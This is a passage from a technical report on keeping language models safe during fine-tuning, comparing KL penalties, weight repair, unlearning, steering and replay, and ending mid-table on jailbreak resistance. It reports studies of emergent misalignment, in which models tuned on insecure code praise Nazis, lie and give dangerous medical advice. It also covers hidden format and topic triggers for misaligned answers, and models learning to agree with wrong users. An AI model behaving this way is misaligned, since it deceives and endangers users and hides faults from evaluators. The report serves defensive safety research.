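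Someone with a finished model can average its weights with the original's or add a repair vector, if the other models used have the same architecture. Unlearning, which is slower, trains the finished model not to give a set of harmful answers (the forget set) while preserving its answers to other prompts (the retain set). Steering changes the activations as the model generates text but leaves the weights alone, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the unrepaired model unless their software also applies the change.

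Customers of a fine-tuning service upload examples and may be able to choose a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data, but they normally can't add a term to the loss or read activations. They can still collect the original model's answers before training, mix them into the new data, and run the same tests on the original and fine-tuned models. They could also avoid fine-tuning. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adapts a model by adding a bias to its token scores, and a customer could leave the bias off for unrelated requests.

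The costs below combine measurements from earlier sections with what each method requires:

| Method | What the developer supplies | Extra memory | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, warm-up | Nothing | None | None, or more steps |
| KL penalty | Reference model, ideally anchor prompts | A second model, or almost none with LoRA | About 25 to 50% |
| Replay | Old prompts and the original model's answers | None | About 100% with one old example per new one |
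| Last-layer penalty | A few harmful prompts | Very little | About 7% |
| EWC | Prompts for estimating importance | Two numbers per weight | One estimate, then little per step |
| Averaging with the original | Original weights | Room for two models | Seconds |
| Weight repair | Base and aligned weights | Room for three models | Seconds |
| Unlearning | Forget and retain sets | As for training | Hours |
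| Steering | Harmful and harmless prompts | Very little | Calibration, then some work on every reply |

Finding the right strength multiplies the work because it requires trying several values. Trying six values of β takes six training runs, whereas producing six strengths of a weight repair takes under two minutes, and only testing them takes long.

### One comparison across methods

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, a code library that puts weight repair, training-time defences, unlearning and steering through the same tests. They fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, making 16 combinations, and averaged the refusal rates from seven tests with about 4,000 prompts in total. Refusals fell in 15 of the 16, by between 0.3 and 64.5 points:

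| Model | Original refusal rate | Mathematics | Code | Everyday instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Training on code barely affected Qwen but nearly eliminated refusals in the smaller Llama, so a developer can't predict drift from the subject of the data alone. Results also differ widely between the tests included in the average. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.5% on HarmBench and 22.1% on AdvBench. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because SafeTune uses a judge model for HarmBench and phrase matching for AdvBench, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

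Seth and colleagues then compared one method of each kind on four of the combinations. Task arithmetic is the weight repair, SafeGrad is a training-time defence that alters the task's gradients, and NPO is an unlearning method. The figures are average refusal rates:

| Model and data | Original | Ordinary SFT | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
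| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The paper marks the highest refusal rate in each row as the best. For a developer who wants the old behaviour back, the best rate is the one closest to the original model's, which gives a different ranking. On mathematics, all three methods moved the refusal rate much further from the original than fine-tuning had. NPO came closest on law, and task arithmetic came closest on both code rows. The extra refusals may be welcome, but they may also extend to harmless requests. SafeTune has a separate test for such refusals, but the comparison doesn't include its results.

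Weight repair was by far the quickest method. Three repairs of a 3-billion-parameter model took between 3 and 17 seconds each, while retraining with a defence takes hours. The repair times appear to exclude the preference training that produced the aligned model needed for the repair. Repairs also need calibration. In a medical case study, task arithmetic at full strength cut refusals to 13.5%.

The training-time defences LookAhead, TAR, LISA, SPPFT, AsFT, Surgery and SAP barely beat ordinary SFT, and their refusal rates did not exceed 22% in tests across model families. Several are meant to resist harmful training data, though, and these tests used only harmless data. In task performance, SafeGrad beat ordinary SFT by 8.9 points in mathematics and 10.1 in law, while a repair called SCRUB reduced mathematics accuracy to zero.

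These results can suggest which methods to try, but they don't support a ranking. Seth and colleagues ran each configuration once, with one random seed and one LoRA recipe (a single pass over the data), and their main measure was refusal. SafeGrad also had an easier starting point, because it repeats the fine-tuning from the original model, while task arithmetic and NPO start from the damaged one. Lexsi Labs, the company behind the library, sells commercial licences for it.

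### Sweeping the coefficient

Coefficients do not transfer well between projects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that people rated answers best at KL coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at 0 and 2. Elcock and colleagues needed 0.5 to halve drift in SFT. The scale of the reward or task loss differs between projects. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that, for this reason, no single coefficient can suit every pair of models in its method.

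A developer should therefore train at several values of β, spaced by factors of about three, and measure task performance and drift for each. They should decide how much drift is acceptable before seeing any results, because a good task score can make almost any loss of refusals look tolerable. Choosing by task score alone tends to favour weak constraints. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), lowering β generally improved DPO models' scores on a test of chat quality until the constraint became too weak.

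Here is an example with invented figures. The original model scores 52% on the new task and refuses 90% of 400 harmful prompts. The developer has decided to accept a change of no more than 5 points in the refusal rate, and compares the models prompt by prompt:

| β | Task accuracy | Change in refusals | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | −22 points | −25.8 to −18.2 |
| 0.01 | 71% | −15 points | −18.4 to −11.6 |
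| 0.03 | 70% | −8 points | −10.8 to −5.2 |
| 0.1 | 68% | −3 points | −5.3 to −0.7 |
| 0.3 | 65% | −1 point | −2.8 to +0.8 |
| 1 | 57% | 0 points | −1.2 to +1.2 |

The measured change at β = 0.1 is within the margin, but part of its interval falls outside, so the developer has to choose 0.3 and give up 3 points of accuracy. With 800 prompts, the interval at 0.1 would have run from about −4.6 to −1.4, and that model would have passed. The developer should decide on the number of prompts in advance, because adding more only after a near miss gives the model a second chance to pass by luck. The chosen model also needs a final test on new prompts, since the best of six runs does well partly by luck.

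Developers can compare methods by plotting task accuracy against drift. They can add curves for different learning rates, LoRA ranks or mixtures with the original weights, and choose the one with the highest accuracy at the acceptable level of drift. KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments and takes little compute to measure, so it can serve as a first screen for loss of skills. Runs that pass this screen still need refusal tests.

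### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let the software adjust β. At each update it calculates

e = (KL − target) / target,

limits e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and sets

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

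If the target is 8 nats and the KL is 12, the raw error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At this maximum rate, β takes about 35 updates to double.

The controller also lowers β when the KL is below the target, so a model will tend to drift all the way to the target even if most of the improvement came earlier. The controller's slow response can also cause problems. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall partway through a run with adaptive control. The paper attributes this to the model having moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. Lambert notes that most developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty, and that TRL, a widely used training library, no longer includes an adaptive controller.

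### Setting a hard limit

A developer can also state the limit directly, by minimising the task loss subject to KL ≤ δ. The standard approach uses a Lagrange multiplier, which here plays the role of β:

task loss + β × (KL − δ), with β ≥ 0.

The software takes a training step with β fixed, measures the KL, and then updates

β ← max(0, β + η(KL − δ)),

where η sets how quickly β responds. At the solution, either the KL equals the limit or β is zero because the limit makes no difference. The final β is also a price: it gives the improvement in the task loss, per nat, from loosening the limit slightly. In the earlier example of two answers with rewards of 0 and 1, a limit of 0.41 nats leads to β = 0.5 and a limit of 1.96 nats to β = 0.2. A limit above 2.3 nats leads to zero, because the model can give the rewarded answer every time without reaching it. *ARES* (2025) uses the same kind of update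 to hold a reasoning model to a KL budget.

In practice, training does not enforce the limit as strictly as the mathematics suggests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, warn that methods which alternate between updating the model and the multiplier often fail to converge. The multiplier can swing up and down because it rises until the model is back within the limit, then falls until the model breaks it again. *BLADE* (2026), an unlearning method, reduces the swings by lowering the multiplier much more slowly than it raises it. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), two runs trained a coding assistant with identical settings and a budget of 1.0 for clarifying questions, but one averaged 0.86 and the other 1.07. A developer therefore has to check the finished model against the limit, whichever training method was used.

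The constraint can be on a measure other than KL, such as accuracy. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning while keeping its accuracy within a tolerance of the reference model's. At each step both models answer the same questions, and the multiplier rises if the trained model's accuracy falls too far behind. A developer could constrain the refusal rate in the same way, although a small batch of prompts gives a noisy estimate of it.

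A model can meet a limit on average and still fail badly in a few cases. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training example its own multiplier, so prompts on which the model breaks the limit gain weight. In one application, they require the probability of refusal to stay above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt, which also guards against excessive refusal. Some limits may be impossible to meet, so their method can loosen individual ones in exchange for a penalty.

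*Beyond Average Safety* does without a stored multiplier. Let a be the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of a safety measure g, which is zero or less when the model is within its limit. The method moves the weights in the direction

−a − λs, with λ = max(0, (κg − s·a) / ‖s‖²).

When the ordinary task step would keep the model within the limit, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, the method makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. The constant κ sets how quickly the model may approach the limit. The guarantee requires exact gradients, but training uses estimates from small batches, so the method can add a safety buffer. The method also requires a separate gradient for the safety examples at every step.

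Before relying on a KL limit, a developer should check which two models it compares. *TROLL* (2025) enforces a strict limit for every token, but it measures change from the model before the latest update, so it does not limit total drift.

### Adjusting β in DPO

DPO needs its own methods for setting β because its β does not multiply a KL penalty. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses β separately for each preference pair by estimating how the model would have behaved if it had been trained with a slightly different value. The calculation reuses scores that DPO already needs.

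Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, uses two feedback loops. The fast one raises β on batches where the model is uncertain, setting it to

β_base × (1 + 4H),

where H measures the uncertainty. The slow one follows a moving average of the KL and multiplies β_base at each step by

exp(0.01 × (average KL − 0.04) / 0.04).

If the KL stays at twice its target of 0.04, β_base grows by 1% per step and reaches about 3.3 times its starting value after the 120 training steps.

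It is doubtful that raising β reduces drift here, and according to the paper, a high β causes it. Let M be the amount, in nats, by which the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one. The size of the DPO gradient is proportional to β × σ(−βM). Raising β increases the gradient until βM reaches about 1.28, then decreases it. At β = 0.1, the preferred answer must have gained 12.8 nats before a higher β makes the updates smaller. In a short run, many pairs probably never get that far, so the slow loop may speed up the drift it is supposed to limit.

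The results don't settle the matter, because Chai does not report the KL the models reached. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on about 300 pairs, AI judges preferred its answers to those of a fixed-β model 86% of the time. Yet it beat the original model in 87% of comparisons, about as often as the fixed-β model did in a smaller test (92% with one judge and 84% with the other). On a set of safety prompts, the judges considered its answer safer than the original model's only 30.5% of the time. All results come from a single seed.

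### Reward per unit of KL

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, derive a value of β from a game. One player deploys a fine-tuned model and collects its reward for each answer. The other watches the answers and stops the game once a statistical test shows that they don't come from the reference model. With a false-alarm rate of α, the best test needs about ln(1/α)/KL answers on average, so the first player's total reward is roughly

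ln(1/α) × average reward / KL.

The best strategy is to maximise reward per nat of KL. The model that does so also maximises the ordinary KL-penalised objective when β equals the maximum reward per nat.

To find this β, the method trains a model at the midpoint of a range and calculates average reward − β × KL. If the result is positive, β is too low and the search continues in the upper half of the range; if negative, it continues in the lower half. Narrowing a range of 0 to 1 to a width of 0.01 takes seven training runs, about as many as a sweep.

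The method still leaves the developer with a number to choose. If the reference model already earned a positive reward, the first player could deploy it unchanged and never be caught. Harris and colleagues therefore subtract the reference model's average reward and a further margin, which they interpret as the smallest improvement worth making. Applying their formula to the example with rewards of 0 and 1 shows how much depends on this margin:

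| Margin | Resulting β | Probability of the rewarded answer | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 12% | 0.002 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 33% | 0.20 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 97% | 2.1 nats |

A developer may find it easier to choose a minimum worthwhile improvement than a value of β, but that minimum still determines how far the model drifts.

The experiments rewarded Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B for writing long continuations of "Once upon a time", and a judge model rated coherence. The search settled near the point where further length began to sharply reduce coherence, while a sweep with the same number of runs mostly produced models nearer the extremes. These experiments only demonstrate the idea, since they used one prompt and a reward for length. The method treats all detectable changes alike, so it gives no special protection to refusals.

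### Signs that β is wrong

When the penalty is too strong, the KL stays near zero and the task score hardly rises. In reinforcement learning, the reward may also start to fall as the KL term grows. Some developers then replace the reference model with the current one and continue training. If training reaches its optimum each time, i rounds give the same model as one round with β/i, because each round multiplies the original probabilities by another factor of exp(reward/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that lowering β did not match the results of these resets in its experiments. After a reset, however, the KL term no longer measures drift from the original model, so a developer who uses resets must keep measuring drift against the first reference.

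When the penalty is too weak, the KL keeps rising after the task score has levelled off, the model refuses fewer of the anchor prompts, or the text becomes repetitive. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded runs that ended above 20 nats because such runs had tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text. A suitable threshold depends on the task and the length of the answers. Lambert treats a very large KL as a likely sign of a bug or a broken model, but also shows a healthy run with no penalty in which the KL rose and then fluctuated.

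### Why early stopping is not enough

Early stopping requires no extra training and is worth including in any sweep, but it can only choose among the checkpoints a training run already produces. Elcock et al. and Vishnubhotla et al. both observed drift early in training, so an early checkpoint is not always safer than the last one.

A penalty can change the path training takes, so that the model drifts less for the same improvement on the new task. In the earlier example, two directions help the new task equally, but one causes 25 times as much drift. Training without a penalty moves equally fast in both. If the task loss and the drift are both quadratic, stopping after 74% of the possible improvement causes 24% of the drift that full training would. A penalty on that drift can reach the same improvement with only 11%, mainly by limiting movement in the more damaging direction.

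This advantage depends on the anchor prompts. If the penalty uses only prompts on which both directions raise it equally, it slows both by the same amount and does no better than stopping early. This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning behaved like early stopping, since they applied the penalty to the same prompts as the reward.

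## Inputs unlike the training data, and repeated updates

A penalty on anchor prompts limits how much the model's outputs change on those prompts, but not on others. Two models can agree exactly on every anchor prompt and still give completely different answers to another prompt. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the penalty usually reduces drift on similar prompts too, but no mathematical bound guarantees by how much.

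Even among the anchor prompts, an average can hide a failure. If the reverse KL rises by 5 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and doesn't change on the rest, the mean rises by only 0.005 nats. At β = 0.1, that adds 0.0005 to the loss, which hardly affects training. But 5 nats is a large change for a single prompt. The reverse KL reaches it when, for example, the tuned model always gives an answer that the original gave about once in 150 attempts. A random set of 500 anchor prompts also has a 61% chance of containing none of the prompts that changed, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

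The mix of prompts can also change once the model is in use. If the same kind of prompt makes up one in 20 questions from a new group of customers, the mean KL on their questions is 0.25 nats, 50 times the mean on the anchor prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on narrowly harmful data causes the most striking changes on prompts far from the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because the model misbehaves in response to harmless questions.

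*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 LoRA, but its cause as contested. It also notes that rescoring identical answers with a different judge or threshold can substantially change the measured rate. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and found it sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign the models almost at once, largely because of a difference in answer length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

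### Defences during training

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests defences that a company could build into its fine-tuning service. A good defence should prevent broad misalignment, keep answers coherent and leave harmless tasks as easy to learn as before. It should also let the model learn the narrow bad behaviour in the data, because this shows whether the defence blocks only the spread of that behaviour or blocks learning in general.

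The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,400 examples of subtly bad code and, separately, of bad legal, medical and security advice. They compared five defences:

- a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, on the training data itself
- a penalty on the distance between the two models' internal features
- steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards, so that the weights have less need to learn it
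- inoculation prompting, which does the same with an instruction to be evil
- interleaving, which mixes in 5% ordinary instruction data

They also tried a selective form of interleaving. It picks the ordinary examples that misaligned models find much less likely than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals. Averaged over the four datasets, the results were:

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers to general questions | Narrow misalignment |
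|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed more than nine-tenths of the broad misalignment on test questions that were not in the training data. It also removed nearly half of the narrow behaviour, and no coefficient eliminated the broad misalignment while fully preserving the narrow behaviour. At a coefficient of 0.03, the model kept almost all the narrow behaviour (34.4%), but its broad misalignment was 10.7%. At 0.3, broad misalignment fell below 0.1%, but the narrow behaviour fell to 4.5%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the model learning less, and the paper has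 no unpenalised model with the same level of narrow misalignment for comparison. Each figure comes from a single run.

The penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied. When Qwen2.5-3B learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning, its accuracy reached 90.7% without the penalty, 87.7% at β = 0.1 and 78.3% at β = 0.3. At β = 1 it reached only 61.3%, below the 66.3% it scored before this training. In a test of reading Faroese, a language the original 7-billion-parameter model could barely handle, the penalty raised the score slightly, from 41.6% to 44.6%.

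The researchers recommend interleaving selected examples, which only slightly reduces how much the model learns. To select the examples, the provider needs a few misaligned models, which it can train once and reuse.

### Separate alignment data

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues applied the KL penalty to separate examples of good behaviour, which serve as the anchor prompts. They compared this with six other ways of learning a task without also learning unwanted behaviour: mixing the examples into the training data, holding internal representations in place, removing the part of the gradient that conflicts with the examples, Safe LoRA, DPO, and O-LoRA, which keeps the new task and the good behaviour in orthogonal low-rank subspaces.

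In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on other subjects with about 300 examples of helpful, honest answers. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs.

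Mixing and the penalty have the same average gradient if the reference model wrote the example answers, so the gap between them may mean the answers came from another source.

Azarbal and colleagues think the model overfitted the small alignment set, learning the examples without keeping the behaviour they represented. They reproduced this in a toy task by training a small Gemma model to name a colour based on a point's position and a trigger word. They then trained it to swap the colours when the trigger word was about positive emotions. Accuracy fell to zero for every other category of trigger word. Adding one word from another category to the training data fixed the answers for that word but did little for the rest of its category. Adding five words helped more and also improved accuracy somewhat in other categories. Words about negative emotions, which are closest in meaning to the changed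 ones, were the hardest to protect.

Coverage also mattered in a more realistic experiment. The researchers trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors in which users proposed only correct answers. The model's arithmetic improved, but it also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. On questions about greatest common divisors, only examples about that same topic prevented this agreement.

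A developer can check for overfitting by leaving some anchor prompts out of the penalty and measuring KL on them after training. If KL is much higher on these held-out prompts than on the prompts in the penalty, the set used in the penalty is too small or too uniform.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results for the penalty in *Inoculation Adapters*. In nine experiments, KL on neutral prompts had the worst trade-off of the four established methods they compared with their own, even with the best of three coefficients chosen each time. They argue that earlier tests favour the penalty because those tests reward a model for confining what it learns to one subject, which is what a penalty on unrelated prompts makes it do. In their experiments, the model also had to generalise something useful. One dataset, for instance, taught it to answer in French and made it misaligned.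 The aim was a model that answered in French everywhere without being misaligned, but a KL penalty opposes both changes.

The confidence intervals were wide, and the experiments included no coefficient above 0.1. But the argument is sound, and it implies that a penalty on unrelated prompts suits developers who want the new behaviour to stay within the new task but is a poor choice if they want it to spread.

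### Misbehaviour that standard questions miss

Mixing in good data can also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for mixtures with up to 90% insecure code. But when a system prompt asked the model to format its answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Models could still misbehave this way after the researchers trained them on 10,000 harmless chats to repair the damage.

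A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether a penalty would remove such triggers or only hide them. The interleaving results above could have the same weakness, since interleaving also dilutes bad data with good. Developers should therefore test prompts that share the format and subject of the fine-tuning data as well as prompts very different from it.

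### Other languages

Harmless training can also have different effects in different languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 everyday examples in English with the help of an AI model and translated them into eight other languages. They tuned six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on each version. Then they ran SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that three of the models fulfilled, before and after training:

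| Model | Training language | Tested in English | Tested in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | as left |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | as left |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
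| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | as left |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Llama became less safe in English but safer in Hindi after the same training. The fall in Qwen's figures may not mean that it became safer, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had degraded the model.

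Testing a fine-tuned model only in English can miss a loss of safety in other languages. Gemma-3-4B, a larger model, hardly changed when it was trained and tested in English, and training in other languages generally made it safer on the English test. But after training in Portuguese, it fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had.

Neither general ability nor internal features reliably indicated whether a model had become less safe. Scores on a short version of MMLU did not consistently track safety. In five of the six models, training in English shifted the internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts the most, yet compliance often changed least. For both Llama models, the smallest internal shifts accompanied the largest rises in harmful compliance.

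The LoRA settings were aggressive, which probably enlarged the effects, though gentler ones also produced drift. Translation also added some noise, particularly in Irish, where 17% of a checked sample of training examples were inaccurate. Hawkins and colleagues didn't test any constraints, so their results don't show whether English anchor prompts would protect against drift in Portuguese. A developer whose users write in several languages can translate the anchor prompts and safety tests, and should have native speakers check the translations.

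### When the reference model is wrong

A constraint also preserves answers that ought to change. Suppose a medical guideline is reversed. The original model gives the old advice with probability 0.99 and the new advice with probability 0.001, and the developer trains it on the new advice with a KL penalty on the same prompts. The method used earlier to find where training settles gives:

| β | Probability of the new advice, reverse KL | Probability of the new advice, forward KL |
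|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 67% |
| 1 | 18% | 50% |

A model trained with reverse KL at a coefficient of 0.5, the value that halved drift for Elcock and colleagues, would still give the old advice about two-thirds of the time.

In the nearest experiment, an artificial one from *In-Training Defenses*, researchers changed the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that + meant multiply, for example, and trained the model on the new rules. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38%, depending on how many symbols had changed. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the model scored 0 to 1%, no better than before training. This is worse than expected from the table, perhaps because every step of a calculation had to be right and the model saw each example only once. The penalty did no harm when the symbols kept their usual meanings, or on Faroese, where the model had to learn something new that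 contradicted little of its earlier training.

Reversing the meaning of a plus sign is a more drastic change than revising a guideline, so these scores don't predict how a real update would go. They show that a coefficient can be harmless on one task and block another completely. Before an update that corrects facts, the developer should remove the affected prompts from the anchor set and replay data, or store corrected answers for them. The developer should also check related prompts, since an old dose may appear in answers about side effects or drug combinations.

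### How small changes add up

Most deployed models need more than one update, and for each one the developer has to choose a reference. The reference can stay fixed at the original model or move to the latest version. With a moving reference, each update starts with a penalty of zero, however far earlier updates have moved the model from the original.

With a moving reference, small changes can accumulate. Suppose the total variation between successive versions is at most 0.1, so no update changes the probability of any set of answers by more than 0.1. The total change from the original is at most the sum of the changes from each update, so five updates could change a probability by up to 0.5. A refusal rate of 90% could fall to 40% without any update exceeding its limit. This is the worst case, since later changes may cancel earlier ones.

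KL doesn't add up in this way. If the probability of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.4 in five equal steps, the reverse KL figures are:

| Update | Probability of refusal | KL from the previous version | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.044 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.028 nats | 0.15 nats |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.023 nats | 0.31 nats |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.020 nats | 0.51 nats |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.020 nats | 0.75 nats |

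The KL divergences of the five steps sum to 0.14 nats, less than a fifth of the final model's actual divergence from the original. By the Fisher approximation, five equal small steps in the same direction produce about 25 times the KL of one. In general, limiting the KL of each step does not limit the KL between the final model and the original. A developer can still bound the overall change by converting each limit to total variation with Pinsker's inequality and adding the results. For example, a limit of 0.02 nats per update guarantees a total variation of at most 0.1 for each update.

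Tests can let changes accumulate in the same way. If a test allows each version to refuse 5% fewer harmful requests than the previous one, after ten updates the model may refuse only about 60% as many as the original.

A fixed reference avoids this, but everything the model learned in earlier updates then counts as divergence, so the penalty discourages those skills during every later update. The original model also becomes more out of date. A developer could use the original as the reference on prompts the model should refuse, and the latest version on prompts that cover recently learned skills.

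### Experiments on successive updates

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, summaries of German news and science questions, one after the other, in all six possible orders. With no protection, average attack success on HarmBench was:

| Model | Original | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
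| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

Harm built up unevenly across the updates. The first update did the most damage on average, and Mistral recovered slightly at the third. The order of the datasets also had a large effect: training Llama on science questions first left attack success at 10.4%, while orders that ended with science questions left it at 47.7% on average. A developer who tests each dataset only on the original model could therefore badly underestimate its effect later in a sequence.

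They then replayed 500 prompts during every update, 350 of them harmful requests. One method kept the model's raw token scores close to the original's, which makes the original a fixed reference. Another trained the model on refusals and helpful answers from a public dataset. The figures are averages over three orders, after all three updates. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests the model answered, then the share of harmless but harmful-sounding ones it refused:

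| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% / 3.9% | 38.3% / 11.1% |
| Matching the original's scores | 46.7% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 74.9% |
| Training on supplied answers | 1.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 77.2% |
| Both | 7.1% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 72.3% |

The fixed reference kept both models close to their original behaviour through three updates, and they learned the new tasks about as well as they did without it. It also preserved the original models' faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harmless ones. Supplied answers made Mistral much safer, but it then refused most of the harmless requests.

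In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compare each updated model with both the previous version and the original. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with a forward KL penalty for diverging from the previous version on 500 safety examples. Reverse KL gave a safety score 1.8 points lower. The method also projects the task's gradients away from directions that matter for safety. After each update, it compares the refusal rate with the original model's and runs extra safety training if the rate has fallen by more than 5%, which happened in three of 15 updates.

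The original model scored 91.4 on a combined measure of refusal, truthfulness and bias. After three updates, it scored 43.6 with ordinary LoRA and 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Average task performance was 62.7 with ordinary LoRA and 61.4 with SafeAnchor. Because SafeAnchor has several parts, this result does not show how well a moving reference works by itself. Neither group trained the same model with both kinds of reference, so the arithmetic above is still the main basis for choosing between them.

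The constraint has to be in place for every update, whichever reference a developer chooses. *In-Training Defenses* cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment appeared after a little further training without the penalty.

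## Adversarial inputs and robust training

The tests described so far mostly assume that people use and train a model in good faith, but some will not. Some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the refusals of a finished model. Other people interfere with the fine-tuning, either by slipping harmful examples into the data or by downloading an open model and training it to be harmful. The developer still controls all of the training when defending against jailbreaks, but in hostile fine-tuning an opponent controls part or all of it.

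### Hostile prompts

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of training objective affects resistance to jailbreaks. They used LoRA to fine-tune five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, and compared six objectives. SFT, SFT with a KL penalty, DPO and inoculation prompting appeared earlier in this report. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token before each prompt to mark the kind of answer wanted. ORPO adds to the SFT loss a term that favours a preferred answer over a rejected one.

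They then tried five kinds of jailbreak on each model. For Llama-3.1-8B, attack success averaged over the jailbreaks and the amounts of training data was:

| Objective | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
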